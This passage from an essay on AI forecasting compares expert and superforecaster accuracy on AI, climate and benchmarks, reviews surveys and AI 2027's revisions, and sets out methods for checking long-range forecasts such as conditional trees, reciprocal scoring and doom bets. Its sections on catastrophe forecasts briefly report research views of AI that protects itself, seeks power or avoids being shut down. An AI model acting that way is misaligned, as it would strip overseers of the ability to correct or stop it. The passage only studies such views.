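| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On each question, the ratio between the two columns gives odds of between two and four to one in favor of the experts' forecasts. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the combined odds are probably closer to those from a single question. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the questions were independent.

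Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

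Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the bottom 3% of participants. Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

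The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views deserved more trust. It found almost no relationship between participants' scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This was a weak test because the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and outcomes can't show which of two groups is more accurate when both made the same predictions.

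### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before the tournament began. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The median forecast for the MATH benchmark in June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate tampering.

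Forecasts for 2025 were better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* survey, the median forecasts were about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI thinks this was partly because people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

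Benchmark forecasts are easy to score but only indirect evidence about AGI. AI developers try to raise their systems' scores on well-known tests, and a system can do well on a test without being able to do the job the test imitates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because AI systems reach the top of the scale.

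### What AI researchers expect

In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked directly about human-level AI. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave this an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

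The 2047 date depends partly on how the researchers combined the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. Sarma and colleagues report that a change in framing alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the survey's date moved between 2022 and 2023.

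The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The date with an even chance of this "full automation of labor" was 2116, down from 2164 the year before but still 69 years later than the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires businesses to deploy the technology, which takes longer than inventing it. But the survey's definition, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, requires only that an occupation become fully automatable, not that businesses deploy the technology.

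An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents expect such machines to exist for two generations without taking over the remaining jobs, and notes that the survey team also found the gap confusing. One possible explanation is that "every occupation" makes people picture the job that is hardest to automate, while "every task" remains abstract. Whatever the cause, the two questions did not measure a single settled forecast. A writer who quotes only the 2047 date for tasks or only the 2116 date for occupations can make the same researchers look alarmed or relaxed.

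AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the questions about automating all tasks and all occupations as measures of the same thing. On this analysis, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Answers varied widely, and a quarter of the experts gave it a chance of 1% or less by 2048.

### A test from mathematics

Events in 2026 have already tested one question from these surveys. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this with earlier forecasts, including those in a newer survey, from December 2024, of over 1,000 AI researchers.

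| Forecast | What AI would do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Even chance within 27 years |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve such a problem | Even chance by about 2054 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | Solve such a problem | 7% by December 2027 |

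The researchers' date was slightly later in the second survey than in the first, although AI had improved in the meantime. If the chance of success was the same every year, an even chance by 2054 implies a probability of about 4.5% within two years, and the expert panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year. A solution in 2026 would therefore be a surprise by either forecast, though one such surprise is weak evidence of bad calibration. The evidence is stronger because Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

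A few people predicted something like this. Todd cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who in July 2025 forecast rapid progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is one example, though, and Todd chose it after the outcome was known.

### The first results from a standing panel

The 60% estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 and plans to run for three years. The panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predicted. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts,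 and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Todd, who sits on the panel and wrote an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, checked some of its forecasts in October 2026:

| Measure | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Below 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Below 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
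| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On these measures, most panelists underestimated AI progress. They were also less accurate than Epoch AI's respondents, whose FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right. By then, AI had already passed the score that most panelists expected for the end of 2026.

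Early checks like Todd's tend to exaggerate the bias toward caution. In October, an observer can already tell that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low if AI has passed the predicted score, but must wait until the year ends to tell that a forecast was too high. Todd also selected the measures and had a stake in the result, although he counts his own forecasts among the failures. But the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for timing or selection to explain away.

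One of the panel's questions asked panelists to predict how many of their colleagues would later judge that AI progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a critic pointed out the difference, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed of the aggressive forecasts is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI fully automates programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group presented this as the single most likely path, but its median dates were later because it thought these events could happen much later than in the scenario but not much earlier.

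In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of progress in the scenario was taking about 18 months. For example, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the method of averaging, and the mean over individual predictions was 75%. In July, with more data, they raised their main estimate from 65% to about 75%.

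Even a detailed forecast can be hard to check, as one of the grades shows. The scenario came with a graph of the length of programming tasks AI could complete, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the published graph showed, but 104% as fast as a central run of the authors' model implied.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027. The forecasters now expect that year to bring AI systems so good at research that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI. They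 also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their model.

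A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence arrives, so the revisions alone don't show poor calibration. The model's apparent miss is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the model's range of outcomes was too narrow. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3 times, and if the speedup was that low, the model didn't miss.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people changed their dates too quickly. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while many skeptics doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. They expect a shortage of data from other kinds of work to slow that step, and the report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks the growing supply of computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

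The leaders of AI companies have a disputed record. Todd finds that they were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results for prominent forecasters. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The ledger deliberately includes the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate does not show how often such people are right.

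### Capability, economic effects and catastrophe

In November 2026 several well-known observers gave new estimates that seem far apart, partly because they concern different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and named the year's advances in mathematics as a major reason. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of his "Minimal AGI" before 2028. In a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

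The results in mathematics support the first two estimates more than they undermine the third. They show that AI can make original discoveries, which many forecasters had doubted. But a proof is far easier to check than a business strategy or a nurse's judgment, and AI systems can practice on mathematical problems whose answers a computer can verify. Erdil's date for full automation depends on work that lacks these advantages.

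Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a mixed record. Superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then, and he reports that none has appeared.

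The forecasters who expected little change in output and jobs deserve only modest credit, because assuming no change would have been as accurate over such a short period. Their success does show that someone can badly underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about its effect on the economy a year or two later. Someone can also be right about AI's abilities and wrong about its economic effect, so AI's results in mathematics don't confirm forecasts of mass unemployment.

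Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are still unresolved, and capability forecasts provide only limited indirect evidence about them. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament clearly underestimated AI progress, but correcting that error would close only part of the gap between their 0.38% estimate of extinction and the experts' higher one. When the organizers asked them to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose only to 1%, a third of the experts' figure. The organizers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts.

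The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that may come to protect itself and seek power. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation.

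Field suggests that better knowledge of these concepts would help the debate. His data can't show that such knowledge would make forecasts more accurate, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of the people he invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks.

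The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI advances. It would be much weaker evidence about their view of extinction, since they put the chance of extinction at only 1% even assuming AGI arrives.

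## How to check forecasts whose outcome is decades away

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 will wait 78 years for the answer. Forecasters normally learn from feedback on their mistakes and are rewarded for taking care, but here the feedback will come too late for either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

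Even waiting until 2100 would tell us little about whose forecasts of human extinction were better. If humanity survives, that will favor the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction caused by AI over the experts' 3% by odds of only 1.03 to 1. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores, so a forecaster who cares only about their score should answer zero, even under a proper scoring rule.

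Researchers have proposed several things to measure in the meantime. None of them is the accuracy of the long-range forecast itself.

### Early events and conditional trees

One substitute is to ask what a forecaster expects to see along the way. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance. They also consider an early warning, such as an AI system causing many deaths by 2035, and say how each answer would change their forecast:

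| Early event by 2035 | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| Does not happen | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0% |

The forecaster should raise their estimate from 4% to 12% if the event happens, and lower it to 2% if 2035 passes without it. These two estimates, weighted by the 20% chance that the event happens and the 80% chance that it doesn't, must average to the original 4%. A forecaster who would become more worried if the event happened should therefore become less worried if it didn't. Someone who would say 12% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't has a current forecast of 5.6%.

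McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this reasoning to develop a way to find good early questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make a final outcome more or less likely, with a probability on each branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what they might see in 2030, 2050 or 2070 that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. They used the answers to write 75 questions with fixed criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

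The researchers ranked questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A question scores low if it asks about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or about a likely event that would change nobody's mind. They expressed the value as a percentage of what the person would gain from knowing the final outcome. In the example above, learning whether the early event happened would cut the forecaster's expected log penalty from 0.168 to 0.152 nats, which is about 10% of the gain from knowing the final outcome.

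The best question in the study, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. For comparison, the researchers took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. One, on Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass the Turing test, scored 0.27%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

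That comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasting sites, since their users choose questions for many reasons besides extinction. It also relies on eight people who spent at most a minute on each question. More importantly, these superforecasters would still have about 94% of their uncertainty after even the best early event.

Early events also test only part of the tree. In the example, forecasters can judge in 2035 whether 20% was a reasonable probability for the warning, but they can't judge the 12% and 2% probabilities for what follows until 2100. This may partly explain why accuracy on the 2022 tournament's first questions had almost no relationship to views about long-range risk.

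Forecasters may also not change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues recorded how forecasters intended to change their minds, and propose checking from 2030 whether they do. A written tree at least makes it harder to explain an event away afterward. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their plans. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research, which would undermine plans that assume AGI is far off.

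A tree's branches show which events go together, whatever the cause, so they do not show what would happen if someone intervened. For example, if a government passes an emergency law on AI, a forecaster who thinks the law reduces the danger might still raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because they take the law as a sign that officials have seen something alarming.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

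Checking early events doesn't score the long-range forecast itself. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring that forecast against other people's forecasts. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If they expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, their best guess at its median is their own best guess at the truth.

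The researchers first tried the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to make ten forecasts about June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, and another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, the winners would be drawn at random.

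| Group | People | Median error of best guesses | Median error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. People who tried to match the panel were as accurate in their best guesses as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups beat the control group. When the researchers also counted the high and low ends of each forecast, the people matching the panel did slightly worse than the people rewarded for accuracy.

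This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it would work on questions about 2100. The forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on what happened, so anyone predicting their forecasts was indirectly predicting the outcomes. On a question about 2100, each group could only try to match the other group's forecasts.

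In August 2020, the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that was never adopted, so the researchers paid each forecaster according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

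The forecasts of total deaths could be checked and were too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. The forecasters' ranges were wide enough that the 2020 figure was unsurprising, and teams can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still rank policies correctly. But reciprocal scoring can't penalize an error that both teams share. If two panels of superforecasters had used it in 2022 to predict AI's mathematical ability, each would probably have been rewarded for making the same low estimates as the other.

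Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method can fail:

- If everyone is asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all give the first figure that a web search turns up. Nobody would gain by working harder alone. The researchers' answer is to recruit at least one person whom everyone knows to be conscientious.
- A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it, since the other group probably hasn't. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.
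- A forecaster may think the other group is biased and copy the bias. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, typically by about 15%.

A large team is less likely to miss an obscure article only if its members find information independently. When a whole profession overlooks the same thing, adding more of its members doesn't help.

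### Checking whether forecasts fit together

An organizer can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, which requires neither an outcome nor a second group. The simplest check is to ask separately for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, which should add up to 100%. If someone gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and, on another page, a 50% chance that it doesn't, the total is 110%. A bettor could sell them two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050 and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't, and make 10 cents whatever happens.

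If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI will arrive and a 50% chance that it won't, the answers contradict each other because they add up to more than 100%. Lowering both by five points, to 55% and 45%, is guaranteed to improve the score. The sum of the two Brier scores, where lower is better, falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if AGI arrives and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. We can therefore know today that the corrected forecast is better, which is rare for long-range forecasts. Forecasts can be checked for other contradictions in the same way, such as rating extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from any cause.

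Forecasts of the same event over different periods should also fit together. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people often judge how dangerous a situation is instead of how likely it is to go wrong within a stated time. Having decided that a regime is aggressive, for instance, they give nearly the same probability for five years as for 25. Others overreact to the longer period. A little arithmetic shows what such answers imply about the later years:

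| Forecast for 5, 10 and 25 years | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10, if it hasn't happened yet | Years 11–25, if it hasn't happened yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 19%, 41% | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 50%, 60%, 60% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 20%, 40%, 100% | 20% | 25% | 100% |

The top row describes a constant risk. The middle row implies that the danger disappears completely after ten years, and the bottom row implies that disaster is certain after ten years. Both are possible because risks change over time, and a forecast is impossible only if its probability falls as the period gets longer. But forecasters who can't name a reason for the change probably didn't mean what their numbers imply.

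Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Someone who is certain that machines will kill everyone in 2040 will pass all of these checks. Tetlock and colleagues point out that two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the true risk is the constant one in the top row and a forecaster says 30%, 35% and 40%. The first figure is three times too high, but the last is almost right because the forecaster barely allowed for the extra time. If an organizer made them compound the 30%, they would say 83% for 25 years, which is much further from the true risk. An organizer who finds incoherent forecasts therefore knows that something is wrong with them, but not which ones to change.

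### What happens when opponents work together

Two people's forecasts can each be perfectly coherent and still differ by a factor of a hundred. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI that much. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The other 11 were experts worried about AI, recruited through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

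Over eight weeks, skeptics and worried experts debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried expert spent 31.

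| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The five-point drop in the worried experts' forecasts overstates the effect of the debate. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The 2022 tournament had also failed to bring the two sides together, but its debates were thin and many experts dropped out. Those explanations are less convincing here, because the participants put in far more time and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They also found no early event that would settle the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as avoiding being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents,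 the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. The skeptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried experts compared AI to the arrival of humans, which had ended badly for many large mammals.

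Academics who have tried working with their opponents report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% found the question too complicated for a yes or no answer. The two sides could test most of these disputes with an experiment, so it is not surprising that eight weeks of discussion about 2100 achieved less.

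Agreement between the two groups would not have shown who was right, but such a project can measure whether people understand each other and where exactly they differ. Its cruxes can also become circular. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That is reasonable if the peers will be reacting to new evidence, but nobody will change their mind if everyone is waiting for everyone else to do so first.

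### Bets on the end of the world

In a bet, each side risks something on a forecast. Even a bet on human extinction can work if the optimist pays first, since the pessimist could never collect after winning. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had paid $100 to Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

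For someone who cares only about the money, the bet is worth taking on Yudkowsky's side if $100 now is worth more than the expected repayment. If p is the chance of doom by 2030 and r is the interest rate after inflation, the two are equal when

100 = 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^13.

Without interest, p is 50%. At a real rate of 3% a year, $100 would grow to about $147 in 13 years, so p falls to about 27%. In 2026 Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, described making the same bet with another pessimist, paying $250 for a promise of $500 on the same date. With less than four years to run, that pessimist needs to be much surer of doom:

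| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | About 44% |
| 5.5% | 0% | About 39% |

The bottom row shows why Caplan called the 2017 bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". At that rate, he could have doubled his money by investing it elsewhere.

A bet shows at most whether each person's probability is above or below the break-even point. Caplan could have taken the 2017 bet while believing in a 20% chance of doom, though he calls the idea fanciful. Yudkowsky had another motive. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and according to the terms, Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to keep the world from ending. Sums this small are also worth risking for publicity alone.

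A pessimist's refusal to bet or borrow is weak evidence of insincerity. Caplan argues that pessimists who meant what they said would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But a loan at 10% above inflation costs 46% over four years, so borrowing to spend now makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom in that time above 32%. Lenders also want security. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one person who was asked about cheaper loans replied that the only ones available were backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest and with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%.

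The terms of Caplan's 2017 bet are unusually clear, since he wins if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. A bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker had less clear terms. In 2017 Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that the stake was $400 for charity.

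The wording of the bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker included a number and a deadline, and probably looked precise enough at the time. Then COVID-19 killed millions of people. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory and Pinker if it had come from animals, but nobody could establish which had happened. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an exchange in the *New Statesman* in June 2021, still discussed whether it was time to name a winner. Pinker later explained in *Steven Pinker the inside story of my Covid bio bet* that neither man had expected the cause to be so unclear, so they hadn't written rules for that case.

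Rees and Pinker eventually agreed to settle their bet by following a question about the virus's origin on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question had a criterion and a deadline. Pinker won, but he accepts that this did not settle the science. Ridley had predicted that the wrong man would probably pay. If Ridley is right about the virus, anyone who scores Rees's forecast by the result of the bet will wrongly count it as a failure.

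Later bettors have handled unclear outcomes in other ways. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan reports that Karnofsky will win $5,000 if AI's effect on the economy is dramatic enough by the end of 2044. Caplan himself will judge whether it plausibly was, which requires a lot of trust. The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, among others, signed a *Growth bet* (2026) on whether economic growth will become very fast, with a neutral arbiter to settle any dispute. MacAskill will pay $10,000 if it doesn't and receive $40,000 if it does, so the bet favors him if he thinks the chance is above 20%. Both sides expect to be alive to collect, so nobody had to pay in advance, and inflation affects both payments equally.

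### When a forecast changes the outcome

None of these methods accounts for the fact that people act on forecasts and can change the outcome by doing so. Sarma and colleagues list this among the obstacles to validating predictions of AGI.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. By the 1990s chipmakers were using the trend as a schedule. They published joint roadmaps of the equipment and materials they would need to keep to it, and a company that expected its rivals to keep up had to plan for the same pace.

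Moore's law was well established before the industry's roadmaps, and it depended on smaller transistors working better and costing less, so belief in the forecast could not have sustained it alone. Still, its long success is weaker evidence for trend forecasting than it seems, because few other technologies have had a whole industry working to meet the forecast.

Warnings can have the opposite effect and make the predicted event less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects it, but people take more precautions when the published forecast is higher, so the actual chance is 0.4 × (1 − p), where p is the published probability. If a forecaster announces 40%, the chance falls to 24%, and over many such warnings the forecaster will look like an alarmist. Only a forecast of about 29% would match the actual chance. But people would then face a 29% chance of disaster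 instead of 24%, so in this case the best-calibrated forecast doesn't prevent the most harm.

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, sometimes no published number can be right. Suppose a government will act only on a forecast of 10% or more, and acting would cut the risk from 20% to 2%. Publishing a forecast of 20% would then lower the risk to 2%, while publishing 2% would leave it at 20%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both the risk if the government acts and the risk if it doesn't. But only the forecast for the decision the government actually makes can be tested.

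The year-2000 computer bug led to that kind of dispute. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

Many engineers believe the repairs prevented serious harm, and they did find real faults in important systems before the deadline. Skeptics reply that countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. That comparison is useful but not decisive, because those countries depended less on computers and many used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The most important repairs may have been necessary and much of the other spending wasted.

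A critic who lists the bug among failed predictions of doom therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question. People who issue warnings could make the opposite assumption and credit themselves with every disaster that doesn't happen. To guard against both assumptions, a forecaster can write down in advance what they expect if nobody acts, which precautions would change that, and what smaller failures should appear wherever people don't take them.

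## How alarming forecasts could draw attention from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that an alarming forecast about one risk can lead people to do less about others. For example, people who hear that AI may kill everyone would do less about wrongful arrests or AI fraud. In the usual account, the forecast gets into the news, the news changes what people worry about, and their worry influences politicians, who move money and staff. At each step, one risk can displace another only if both need something that is in short supply.

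### From forecast to budget

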